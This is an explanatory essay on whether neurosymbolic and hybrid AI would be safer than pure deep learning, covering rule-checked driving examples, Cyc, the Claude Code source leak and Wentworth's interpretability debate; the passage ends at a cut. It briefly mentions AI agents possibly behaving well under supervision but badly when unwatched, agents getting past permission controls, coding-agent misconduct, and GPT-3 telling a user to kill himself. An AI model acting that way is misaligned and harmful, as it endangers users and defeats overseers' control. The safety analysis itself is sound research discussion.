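# Would neurosymbolic and hybrid AI be safer than pure deep learning?

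## What hybrid systems are, and what "safer" can mean

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to named items. Symbolic methods were an early leading approach to AI, but neural networks overtook them in the early 2010s and now underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Interest in combining the two has risen steeply since about 2021, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, and some of that interest concerns safety. Proponents argue that a system with readable rules should be easier to understand, check and correct than one whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Critics reply that the symbols may mislead, or that explicit goals and planning could make a system more dangerous.

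The wider term "hybrid system" covers any system that combines learned networks with explicitly designed parts for reasoning, planning or checking. People who argue about whether such systems are safer often have different systems in mind and mean different things by "safer".

### Networks, symbols and three ways of joining them

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the total and sends the result to the next layer. A training program sets the weights by comparing the network's output with the right answer for one example after another, each time adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning applies this method to networks with many layers. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and a single weight usually doesn't stand for anything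 a person could name. Most people use "pure deep learning" to mean an end-to-end system, in which one such network maps the raw input to the final output with no hand-specified step in between.

A symbolic component works on discrete, named items (facts, rules, plans) by an explicit procedure such as logical deduction or search. Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984, is a clear example. Its staff wrote common-sense statements in a logical language, including that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. A deduction program can conclude from these that seeing your child would make you smile, and a person can read every step. The weakness is that the program allows for exceptions, such as parents who don't love their children, only where somebody has written them in.

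Using words does not by itself make a component symbolic. Many language models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before an answer, but no explicit procedure derives each line from the one before. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by seventeen researchers, describes this as an informal and latent form of reasoning and places it at the implicit end of a scale, with formal logic at the other end.

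There are three main ways to combine the two kinds of component. In one, a network turns raw data into symbols and passes them to a reasoner. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, built a system in which a network recognises the objects in a picture and a symbolic algorithm answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. According to Mao, in a Nature article reprinted by Scientific American, a pure network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on the task, and the hybrid needs a tenth as many.

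Another way is to train a network to respect rules. Engineers translate a rule into a penalty and add it to the error that training reduces. After training, only the network remains, and nothing in it forces the rule to hold. Belle and Marcus (2026), who advocate for the field, concede in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that networks trained this way may not obey the rules afterwards. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, also distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. They write that enforcement requires an explicit layer that checks each output or action and can reject or repair it. Researchers call this layer a shield when it guards an agent's actions.

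The remaining way, now the most common in commercial products, is for a network, usually a language model, to call symbolic tools. The model might turn a word problem into a short Python program, have an interpreter run it, and put the result back into words. The interpreter will do the arithmetic correctly, but Chiatti and colleagues point out that the outcome also depends on which tool the model selects and how it combines the results, and that both steps are often brittle.

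The computer scientist Henry Kautz has a finer taxonomy of six types, sorted by which part calls, feeds or contains the other. One type includes AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which a symbolic search through possible moves uses neural networks to evaluate positions. Another is broad enough to include ordinary language models, because their inputs and outputs are words. AlphaGo's search is also an explicit planner, a component that searches for the sequence of actions that best meets a stated objective.

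### One decision, traced through two cars

Marra and colleagues discuss a small example that is useful for the whole subject: a driving system that must stop for a red light or for a pedestrian. Suppose the car approaches a crossing. The light is green, and a woman steps off the kerb. (The figures below are invented.)

In the end-to-end version, the network takes in the camera picture as a long list of brightness values and outputs a single number for "brake", say 0.91. The number is above the threshold of 0.5, so the car brakes. This is the right decision, but an engineer who wants to know why the car made it can inspect only the weights and the intermediate numbers computed by the layers. The network may have responded to the woman, the shadow on the crossing, or the brake lights of the car in front. It was trained on pictures labelled "stop" and "go", so it could have learned to use any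 feature that correlated with those labels.

The hybrid version has the same camera, but its network outputs two probabilities, 0.03 for "red light" and 0.94 for "pedestrian". A separate piece of code holds the rule *stop if red light or pedestrian*. In the simplest design, the code rounds each number to true or false, finds "pedestrian" true, and brakes. A more careful design keeps the probabilities. If the two events are independent, the chance that neither holds is 0.97 × 0.06, or about 0.06, so the probability that the car has to stop is about 0.94.

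The middle of the second trace is readable. The car stopped because "pedestrian" was true and "red light" was false, and anyone can check that the rule then requires braking. But the trace gives no reason for the 0.94. Marra and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but leaves open how the network produced its symbols. The link between the symbol "pedestrian" and actual people in the road is called symbol grounding. In this car, the network alone supplies that link, and a network can attach a meaning to a symbol that its designers never intended.

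Engineers can instead use the same rule during training. They give the network a third output, "stop", and a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that its outputs satisfy the rule (researchers call this a semantic loss). At the crossing above, the probability that the car must stop is 0.94. If the network gives "stop" a probability of only 0.6, the chance of a violation is 0.94 × 0.4, or 0.376, and the penalty is −ln 0.624, about 0.47. Raising "stop" to 0.95 reduces the penalty to about 0.05, so training pushes the network towards braking in pictures like this one. At a crossing unlike any in the training data, that push may have had no effect, and the car has no separate rule to catch the mistake.

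With tool calling, a language model driving the car might query a database of traffic rules. Those rules would be as explicit as the code in the hybrid car, but the model would determine whether the query is sent and what happens to the answer.

### Four properties under one word

The most familiar sense of "safer" is interpretability, meaning that people can understand what the system does and why. This has to be tested with people. Researchers could show some volunteers the hybrid car's two symbols and its rule, and show others the end-to-end network with the best visualisation available. They could then ask everyone to predict what the car will do at new crossings or to find the cause of a failure. If the volunteers with the symbols do no better, the symbols have not made the system more understandable, even if they look easy to read.

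A system is verifiable if we can prove that it meets a specification, which is a precise statement, usually in logic, of what the system must or must not do. Formal verification is a mathematical proof of this for the system or a model of it. The rule in the hybrid car has two true-or-false inputs, so we can verify it in a minute by checking all four cases. But this proves only that the car brakes whenever the network outputs "pedestrian". People want to know that it brakes whenever there *is* a pedestrian, which also depends on the network and the street. We therefore need to check whether a proof exists and whether its assumptions hold where the car drives, since one counterexample on the road would show that they don't.

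A system can have one of these properties without the other. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can check each step, so its finished proofs come with a guarantee. But Chiatti and colleagues note that the system cannot explain why it proposes one intermediate result rather than another.

Controllability means that people can correct the system or stop it, and the way to find out is to intervene. Marra and colleagues extend their example to an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights and must still stop for pedestrians. In the hybrid car an engineer deletes "red light" from the rule. The end-to-end car needs new data and more training, with no assurance that the rest of its behaviour stays as it was. Either way the test is the same: make the change, then see whether the car does the new thing and whether anything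 else moved. (The short edit works only if "pedestrian" still picks out pedestrians.)

Stopping a system matters most when it is agentic, that is, when it acts over many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the difference between asking and enforcing. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) classes a written instruction in a project file as a preference and a permission rule as a control. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the agent can only read files by default, and needs a person's approval to edit them or run commands, unless the user turns on automatic approval. None of these controls requires anyone to understand the network inside, so even a quite opaque system can be fairly easy to stop as long as the controls hold. To check that they do, an observer would want to see them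 tested in cases where getting past them would help the agent finish its task.

The last property is that the system does not pursue harmful ends. It is the hardest to observe, because a system that behaves well under supervision may behave badly elsewhere. The informative cases are those in which a harmful action would serve the system's objective and nothing suggests that anyone is watching. Incidents with language-model agents are evidence of roughly this kind. A system can have the other three properties and still lack this one. For example, a planner built to maximise a fraudster's takings could have a legible objective, run on software that provably carries out every instruction, and halt on command, but it would still be harmful in the fraudster's hands. Even when a planner's objective is benign, people cannot tell from reading it which means the planner's search will find.

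Researchers have worked out some of these properties in more detail than others. The framework of Chiatti and colleagues has four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. Assurances correspond closely to verifiability. Interfacing covers explanations from system to user, which is interpretability, and guidance from user to system, which is part of controllability. No scale measures the goals a system pursues. Someone who claims that neurosymbolic systems are more trustworthy could therefore be right about proofs and explanations without addressing the systems' goals, which worry many people most.

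### Is Claude Code neurosymbolic?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known advocates of neurosymbolic AI, counts Claude Code, which he considers the industry's biggest recent success, as neurosymbolic. On 31 March 2026, a packaging mistake exposed Claude Code's source code. Anthropic confirmed the leak to Fortune (2026), which put it at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. The exposed code was the harness, the ordinary software around a language model that runs its loop, gives it tools and limits what it may do. The model's weights did not leak.

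In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus takes the leak as proof that Claude Code is neurosymbolic. He describes one file, print.ts, as a 3,167-line kernel consisting of a large if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop. He thinks the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it at once. He adds that any system that calls code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of its work. In a post on X, which traeai reproduces, he counts 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

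Tech Trenches' essay *The Snake That Ate Itself* gives the same figures for print.ts but describes the 3,167 lines as a single, badly engineered function that mixes the agent's run loop with rate limiting, authentication, plugin loading and interruption handling. It is also doubtful that print.ts is the kernel. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the same leak, places the central loop in query.ts, a different file of 1,729 lines. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, counts 43 tools in the March snapshot. These corrections concern details, since a deterministic loop and dozens of tools do exist. Marcus himself calls the symbolic code "a mess" and the whole system only a starting point.

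The more serious objection is that branches that handle a failed login or a dropped connection, though explicit and deterministic, hold no knowledge about the user's programming problem and draw no conclusions about it. If such branches are enough to make a system neurosymbolic, almost any software product that contains a neural network qualifies. A reader commenting on Marcus's essay makes the related point that OpenAI already screened the output of GPT-3, an early language model, with simple string matching. The example is also in some tension with Marcus's own picture of a good hybrid. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes systems in which neural networks do the pattern recognition alongside classical AI, but by his account of print.ts, the classical code in Claude Code does the pattern matching.

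The word "neurosymbolic" therefore has a broad use and a narrow one. In the broad use, it describes any system that joins a neural network to explicit symbolic code. Marcus and many others use it this way. Chiatti and colleagues, for example, write that the symbolic component can be "any computer program", such as one that a language model uses as a tool for reasoning. In the narrow use, the symbolic part must itself hold knowledge about the problem and do the reasoning, as the rule does in the hybrid car. Belle and Marcus mention in a footnote that there is a debate over whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, but they don't discuss it further. A SAT solver works out whether anything can satisfy a given set of logical conditions, while an interpreter carries out whatever instructions it receives, so any reasoning about the problem is in the program that the language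 model wrote.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes the abilities inside the model, the harness that engineers supply, and the code that the agent writes and runs during a task. The supplied harness mostly falls outside the narrow use of the term. The code that the agent writes is a borderline case, because it may well encode the problem and compute the answer in explicit steps, but a neural network wrote those steps.

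| System | Symbolic part | Broad use | Narrow use |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end car | None | No | No |
| Car with a separate stop rule | Rule over "red light" and "pedestrian" | Yes | Yes |
| Car trained with a rule penalty | Rule present in training only | Yes | Doubtful |
| AlphaProof | Lean proof checker | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code | Harness, tools, code the agent writes | Yes | Harness no; written code arguable |

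Marcus also claims that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The evidence for this is thin. Barbaste and colleagues found that the sophistication of an agent's loop does not predict its benchmark results. Mini-SWE-Agent, which has one tool and a harness of about 100 lines, has a reported score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, against 72.7% for Claude Code. The comparison is rough because each agent's developers measured their own score, with different models and at different dates, but it counts against the idea that half a million lines of symbolic code explain Claude Code's performance. Symbolic parts may still help. Even Mini-SWE-Agent has a loop and runs commands, and Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which better tools and memory accounted for the improvement over a bare harness,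 while changes to the written prompt alone did not.

Barbaste and colleagues observe that most of the code in the large harnesses serves purposes other than completing the task, such as safety, user experience and room for extensions. That weakens Marcus's case about capability, but permission rules and isolation from the rest of the computer bear directly on controllability. A harness might therefore make an agent a good deal safer even if it adds little to the agent's intelligence.

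If "hybrid" is defined broadly, nearly every agent that companies now sell is a hybrid. These agents' permission systems count as evidence for the safety of hybrids, their failures count against it, and there are hardly any pure systems in commercial use to compare them with. If the term is defined narrowly, the evidence comes from systems like AlphaProof or the car with its rule, where explicit reasoning is easy to isolate and the tasks are mostly small or formal. An advocate who cites proofs about the narrow group and the commercial success of the broad group has not described a single system that has both. A critic who blames explicit reasoning for a coding agent's misconduct also confuses the two groups, unless the agent's explicit part did the reasoning.

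## Who says hybrid systems would be safer, and on what grounds

The best-known arguments that hybrids would be safer come from Marcus, his co-author Ernest Davis, Doug Lenat and the computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez. They agree that language models are unreliable, partly because nobody can locate the knowledge inside them. They disagree on the remedy, and in some of their texts they criticize language models without discussing hybrids.

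### Instructions that do not bind

In December 2025 Marcus told an audience that people can't really align language models, meaning make them reliably do what people want. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (artificial general intelligence) reports his examples. Developers tell a model not to hallucinate, or make things up, and it still does. They tell it not to harm humans and it still does, "or at least potentially". He blamed the models' lack of a world model, an internal picture of how things work, and called for a much stronger solution to the alignment problem. In the remarks Axios reports, he doesn't name hybrids as that solution.

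The example about harm goes back at least to the 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, in which Marcus and Davis argued that machines need concepts such as time, space and causality. A short review, also called *Rebooting AI* (McLaughlin, 2019), reports their view that researchers could program machines with these concepts to understand general instructions, including that a robot may not injure a human being. In the essay *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, Marcus and Davis (2019) supported this argument with ordinary failures. Teslas on Autopilot had crashed into stopped vehicles, and Amazon's face recognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with arrest photos.

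Marcus explained how hybrid systems would supposedly be safer in a 2021 Carnegie Council podcast, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*. Somebody had tried out GPT-3 as a suicide-prevention counsellor, and when the user asked whether to kill himself, the system replied that he should. Marcus said that in ordinary software, a programmer would add a validity check that finds and rules out every answer encouraging suicide, much as a database query finds every record with a given ZIP code. He thought nobody could write that check for GPT-3, because it has no readable internal representation to search.

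This overstates the difficulty in one way, since a developer can always inspect the output instead. But a list of forbidden phrases will miss encouragement that is worded differently. Catching that requires a component that recognises encouragement in general, which today would almost certainly be another neural network.

The older complaint is that the machine doesn't understand what "injure" means, and the newer one is that it may ignore an instruction it does understand. The older complaint has lost much of its force, because current language models can discuss at length what counts as harm. Explicit concepts would help with understanding, but obedience requires something that can recognise forbidden actions and block them. Suppose a warehouse robot has the rule "never take an action that injures a person". Before it pushes a trolley, some component has to predict from camera images whether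 the trolley will hit anyone. Even if the robot always follows the rule, the rule protects people only to the extent that this prediction is accurate.

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, argues for hybrids and expects symbols to make a system more reliable. In one of his examples, a simple network learns to copy binary numbers from training examples that all end in 0, such as 0010, 1000 and 1010. Given 1111, a person who has seen the examples answers 1111, but the network typically answers 1110 because the last digit was always 0 in training. The symbolic rule *f*(*x*) = *x* applies to any number, whether or not it resembles the training examples, because *x* is a variable. Marcus therefore wants systems that combine learning with operations over variables, large stores of explicit knowledge, reasoning, and models of the situation that the system updates as things change.

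Marcus only briefly connects this argument to safety. Near the end of the paper, he writes that safety and reliability need systems with a rich causal understanding of the world. In a later essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he says that working out how systems can learn symbolic abstractions might bring us closer to AI that is "safe, trustworthy and interpretable". Neither passage explains how causal understanding or symbolic abstractions would make AI safer. In an essay quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2025), he also says only that the new approach "may" turn out to be neurosymbolic.

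### Knowledge that people can audit

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what a trustworthy system would need. It is mostly Lenat's work. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus (2023) calls himself a junior partner on the paper, which both men knew would probably be Lenat's last.

Lenat and Marcus list sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy system should have, and several bear on safety. It should be able to explain any answer, so that someone who keeps asking "why?" eventually reaches basic facts with a known source. It should revise its beliefs when new information arrives and, in critical uses, tell people when it has withdrawn an earlier answer. It should recognize when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Its ethical principles should be explicit, and everyone it affects should be able to inspect the current version. They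 admit that such principles conflict (a doctor hurts a patient when resetting a dislocated shoulder) and that people will never fully agree on them.

Lenat and Marcus take Cyc as their model. It holds tens of millions of hand-written rules and took about 2,000 person-years to build. For each conclusion, it gives a complete trace of the reasoning, with the origin of every fact and rule. The two caution that although the logic is sound, nearly all the rules are true only by default, so Cyc produces arguments, not proofs. It gathers arguments for and against a conclusion and gives priority to the more specific ones. For example, suppose Cyc has the rules that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. It will conclude that Fred, who lives in Vitoria, speaks Basque at home. In fact, most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. The trace would show the false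 rule, but a reader would have to know the city to spot it.

Long chains make this worse, as Lenat and Marcus acknowledge. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step used a separate rule that holds 99% of the time, and the exceptions were independent, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power 100). The trace lets an auditor find the weak step if they have the time and knowledge to go through all hundred.

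Cyc's reasoning engine has also moved away from textbook logic. It once used a general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat noticed that over a million queries in a row had timed out on it, and his team switched it off about ten years before the paper. More than 1,100 specialised reasoners now handle queries, each with its own shortcuts. This makes Cyc fast enough to use, but an auditor has to trust all of those reasoners as well as the rules.

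Outsiders have had little chance to do any of this auditing. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which shares the aims of Lenat and Marcus, describes Cyc as proprietary and says it has had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, the company that owns it. Because its rule base is closed, Cyc is an odd model for a system whose principles everyone should be able to inspect.

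Lenat and Marcus write that any trustworthy general AI will have to combine Cyc, or something like it, with a language model. Cyc could, for instance, flag a language model's false statements or supply the obvious truths that nobody bothers to write down. Their best evidence comes from a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical methods had found many correlations between DNA mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation, in one case running from a mutation through a protein to early osteoporosis. The chains usually implied a further prediction, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that researchers could test against the patient records.

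### Moving rules in and out of a network

d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, connects the subject to the largest worry about AI. He writes that the opacity of AI development since ChatGPT contributes to fears of existential risk, meaning fears that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. This is a claim about why people are afraid, and he doesn't argue that opacity raises the risk itself. In a companion essay, d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *AI beyond ChatGPT*, a nearly identical sentence mentions only fears of a financial bubble.

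He criticizes reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. He considers this method expensive and objects that it fixes failures one at a time, after they happen. He would replace it with what he calls the neurosymbolic cycle, in which engineers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason formally about them, and train the corrected rules back into the network before it sees more data.

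Suppose a network learns from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. Engineers might extract a rule for chaining comparisons: if a red tower is taller than a blue one, it is also taller than any tower shorter than the blue one. They can check this rule and reuse it in a network that compares handwritten digits, where nothing in the image of a 7 shows that it is more than a 3. Extracted rules can also be used to answer what-if questions. For example, if an extracted rule is that one group of neurons activates another, a doctor could ask for the smallest change to the first group that would push the probability of the second below 0.5. d'Avila Garcez calls the general idea "alignment via knowledge sharing".

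How much an auditor can learn from extracted rules depends on how closely they match the network, which researchers call fidelity. If the rules matched the network on, say, 98 of every 100 test cases, an auditor could not rely on them for the other two, which could easily include rare dangerous behaviour. As with any rule penalty, training rules back into the network doesn't guarantee that the finished network will follow them.

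d'Avila Garcez is frank about the limits. He calls extracting knowledge from large language models a daunting task, "if not impossible". He also says that the extracted rules describe the network and not the world, and that repeating the cycle should bring the two closer but comes with no guarantees. His remedy is therefore weakest for the very systems that cause the fear he starts from. The case study in his companion essay is much smaller, a network that predicts problem gambling, from which researchers extracted rules and tested for indirect gender bias. He presents this as one part of a system of accountability that also needs audits, accreditation and investigative journalism.

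He writes that a symbolic description of a network keeps errors from accumulating as they do when the network computes step after step. This claim conflicts with the caution of Lenat and Marcus. A valid deduction adds no error of its own, but if the extracted rules are only approximately right, their exceptions accumulate along the chain of deductions, just as Cyc's do.

He doesn't count every hybrid as safe, either. In a footnote, he says that an agent that writes and runs code becomes neurosymbolic once it includes symbolic manipulation. He attributes the justified worries about such agents to running code without a formal semantics, an exact account of what the symbols mean. His safety claim therefore covers only hybrids whose symbols have such an account, which excludes most coding agents now on sale.

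### Designing a system to be understood

The safety researchers David Krueger and Stuart Russell argue more generally that building a system so that people can understand it may work better than training an opaque one and reverse-engineering it afterwards. Russell makes this argument in his programme of "well-founded" AI. Krueger has debated the point with John Wentworth, who doubts that explicit symbols are any easier to interpret.

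The idea is attractive because engineers who build a system from parts with known jobs can test each part against its job, whereas researchers studying a trained network must first discover what its parts are. The idea also supports some proposals for provable safety, which need precisely defined components. But the argument applies to any system built from such parts, symbolic or not. Marcus notes, for example, that Yann LeCun's proposed architecture has six built-in modules, most of them trainable. And if a hybrid contains a large network trained in the usual way, somebody still has to reverse-engineer that network.

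### The shared argument, premise by premise

None of these people sets out the whole argument in one place, but their texts fit a common pattern:

1. The system stores its knowledge in named symbols.
2. People can read the symbols.
3. What people can read, they can check.
4. What people can check, they can correct.

The conclusion is that a hybrid system is safer than a network whose knowledge nobody can read. Together, the premises support the claim that the system is interpretable, verifiable and controllable, but each premise needs a different kind of evidence.

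| Premise | Sense of "safer" | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is in named symbols | Interpretability, and the other properties through it | Experiments on whether networks give symbols their intended meanings |
| People can read the symbols | Interpretability | Experiments in which people predict or debug a system |
| What people can read, they can check | Verifiability | Formal proofs, with their assumptions |
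| What people can check, they can correct | Controllability | Interventions on systems, and the record of systems in use |

Researchers in the field treat the premise about named symbols as something still to be achieved. Marra and colleagues name two major challenges for neurosymbolic AI. One is ensuring that the neural and symbolic components agree on what the symbols mean, and the other is the amount of computation that symbolic reasoning and learning require. A hybrid system may also hold little of its knowledge in symbols. In the car with the stop rule, for example, only one line was symbolic, and the network held everything about what a pedestrian looks like.

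*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the boldest claim about readability, that human-understandable symbols establish a "lingua franca" between people and machines. A description of the software can't settle whether this is true, because the claim is about people. Readability also depends on scale. Anybody can read one of Cyc's rules, but reading ten million of them at ten seconds each would take about fourteen years of full-time work.

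A program could check what a hybrid system produces without a person reading it. Chiatti and colleagues want verifiable constraints on a model's outputs, and *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) proposes robots whose plans a machine can check against an explicit specification. People would still have to read the specification, which is usually far shorter than the plans, and decide whether it describes what they want. This is probably a better argument for hybrids than the one about readable knowledge. However, the robot checks its plan against its own estimate of its surroundings, so a plan can pass even when that estimate is wrong about where somebody is standing.

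As for correction, *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* suggests writing the conditions for adjusting a machine's autonomy as symbolic rules, which would be easy to change. Cyc has a tool that warns its editors when a new rule seems to contradict an old one. But Lenat and Marcus also say that Cyc could draw tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning, so an editor can see which rule changed but only a tiny share of the results.

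None of the premises is about the goals a system pursues. The requirement for explicit ethics comes closest. We can read a code of ethics to see what its designers asked for, but we can't tell from it whether the system acts on it, which is the question Marcus originally raised about language models.

### From unreliable language models to safe hybrids

These texts draw much of their persuasive force from the failures of language models. *The Next Decade in AI* relies heavily on examples from GPT-2, a 2019 model that, when asked where someone's dry cleaning was, answered that it was at their mother's house. Lenat and Marcus point to references that ChatGPT invented. Many of these examples are now old, but even current failures would show only that language models are unreliable, not that hybrids are safe.

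Marcus says in *The Next Decade in AI* that hybrid architectures are necessary for robust intelligence "but not sufficient", so a system can be a hybrid and still be unreliable. He adds in a footnote that reliability doesn't guarantee trustworthiness, which also requires values and good engineering practice, so even a reliable hybrid could be unsafe.

An experiment that Lenat and Marcus describe shows how the first gap can arise in a hybrid. They asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's logical language. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked nearly right, but it had the date touching the blue object and left out "you". Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts, and newer models would surely make fewer mistakes of this kind. But if one gets through, the reasoner will reason correctly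 about the wrong question and give a complete trace for its answer.

The second gap is that Marcus's definition of robust AI doesn't cover the system's goals. He defines it as intelligence that can be counted on to apply what it knows across a wide range of problems. A system could meet that definition and still have bad goals, and greater competence would then make it more dangerous.

*The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus's later essay on deep learning, his paper with Lenat and both of d'Avila Garcez's essays argue directly for hybrids. In his 2025 remarks, Marcus argues against language models without proposing a design to replace them. In his 2021 podcast, he also mainly attacks language models, although he calls for a system with an inner structure that programmers can work on.

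Some people in AI safety circles reply that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic architecture that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. Supporters sometimes mention HOUDINI, which searches for programs that combine small neural networks with standard functions such as "map". Such a program might use "map" to apply a digit-reading network to each picture in a list, then add up the results. The program is easy to follow, but the digit reader is still a neural network, and its mistakes carry over into the sum.

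Cyc is also a weak answer to the blunt reply. It can explain itself, but Marcus concedes that it can't model a situation from text or images without programmers doing it by hand, so it can't take over the work that makes language models worrying. Still, the reply is that nobody has found a safer design, and few people have looked. Even one person who gives this reply thinks the shortage of alignment research on such systems is a big mistake.

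People on that side of the debate also disagree about whether a safer design would make any difference. Some think an architecture with strong safety guarantees would easily attract money and staff. Others think competition would keep the leading companies on their present course unless regulation or technical limits slowed them down. A compromise is to develop a hybrid just far enough to show that it works, is safer and would cause only a modest delay, and then to persuade the leading companies to adopt it.

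## Whether explicit symbols make a system easier to understand

The symbols in a hybrid system can help people check and correct it only if people can tell what the symbols mean. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth (2022) doubts that they can. He thinks logical and probabilistic models look clearer than neural networks largely because people have given their parts familiar names.

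### A diagram without its labels

Wentworth's example is a small causal diagram of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl used. In it, the season affects both the chance of rain and the use of a garden sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

The diagram seems so clear because its inferences are much like the ones people make about wet pavements. In an invented example, it rains on 10% of summer days and the sprinkler runs on 50%, independently, and either one always wets the pavement. The pavement is then wet with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If someone sees that it is wet, the probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. If they then learn that it rained, the probability falls back to 0.5, because the rain already accounts for the water.

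If the names of the five variables are replaced with the letters A to E, the program does exactly the same calculations. The probability of C is still 0.91 given D, and 0.5 given both B and D. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe his sleep. The season affects the temperature of his room and how much he exercises, both of these affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how productive he is the next day. Somebody who had only the letters couldn't tell whether the model was about weather or sleep.

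After the change, a reader can still see that A influences E only through the other variables, that B and C are alternative causes of D, and that forcing C to be true would not change B. Readers can rarely see this much at a glance in a trained network. But the link between B and rain is gone, and Wentworth holds that finding such links is exactly what interpretability is about. When researchers study an image network, a typical success is finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees. Finding out what B stands for is the same kind of task. He concludes that people are no better at checking whether a node labelled "tree" tracks trees than at checking this for a neuron. He suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, since a network has no labels to mislead people into thinking they understand it.

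The labels can also be removed from the hybrid car's stop rule. The rule then reads *brake if X1 or X2*, and the car drives just as before. To learn what X2 means, an engineer would have to show the network many pictures and see when the number rises, which is also how people investigate a neuron in the end-to-end car. The engineer has a head start, though, because there are only two numbers to investigate and the rule shows how each one affects the brakes.

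### What the replies win back

Some readers replied that Wentworth had removed something that belongs to the model. The names usually come with the data. The hybrid car's output is called "pedestrian" because people marked the pedestrians in its training pictures. This makes the label some evidence of what the network learned, though weaker evidence than it looks, since the network may still have learned an unintended meaning. (There are formal results on when this can happen.)

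Others argued that a person's mistake is easier to fix than an opaque learned one. One example was a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Its designer can predict that it will fail in a leafless forest in winter, but nobody can predict where a trained detector will fail by looking at its weights. Wentworth replied that he would call the green-pixel detector uninterpretable, because it is wrong to interpret it as a tree detector. The disagreement is partly about what "interpretable" means. The critics' sense seems more useful for safety, because people can guard against failures they can predict.

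In older systems, the link between a symbol and the world is often simple enough to inspect. A program can take the value of "season" from a calendar and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. This works for anything an instrument measures directly. The hybrid car needs a network because no instrument can directly measure whether something is a pedestrian.

Wentworth replied that the variables in large hand-written programs also drift from what their names suggest, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. He conceded that the problem is much worse in a learned system than in a hand-written one of the same size, which means that hand-written symbols do have an advantage. But he argued that nobody can write by hand a logical system that does what deep learning does. A logical system that could do it would have to learn most of its contents, and its symbols would then need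 the same checking as neurons.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the main point but thought Wentworth's title was too strong. He would have preferred one saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too. Suppose a deep network needs *N* unlabelled parameters to solve a problem, and a probabilistic program needs only *M*. If *M* is 5 and *N* is 5,000, the program is plainly easier to understand. If *M* is a trillion and *N* is a quadrillion, people can understand neither, even though the program is still a thousand times smaller.

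Another reply is that the structure left after the labels are removed still helps people understand the system. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a standard inference procedure on a huge web of probabilities, they would regard this as great progress, even if they couldn't say what most of the items in the web stood for. Someone who builds the web directly knows the structure and the procedure from the start. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it.

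Program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits the data, probably gives the best examples of readable structure. One such system models a series of measurements by combining a few building blocks, such as a straight-line trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change. If the search returns "trend plus cycle" for a shop's monthly sales, an analyst can see that sales are growing and also rise and fall with the time of year. The labels matter much less here, because if we renamed the cycle block K3, its formula would still produce a repeating curve, and a mathematician could work this out without seeing any data.

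Wentworth's argument applies fully only to symbols whose meaning depends on a link to something outside the program, such as "rain" and "pedestrian". The debate tends to overlook this limit. Other symbols, such as "periodic" and the statements about numbers that AlphaProof proves, get their meaning entirely from their definitions. But most of the symbols that matter for safety do depend on such a link, including the "people" and "injure" in a rule against injuring people.

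### Repairing a car or taming an elephant

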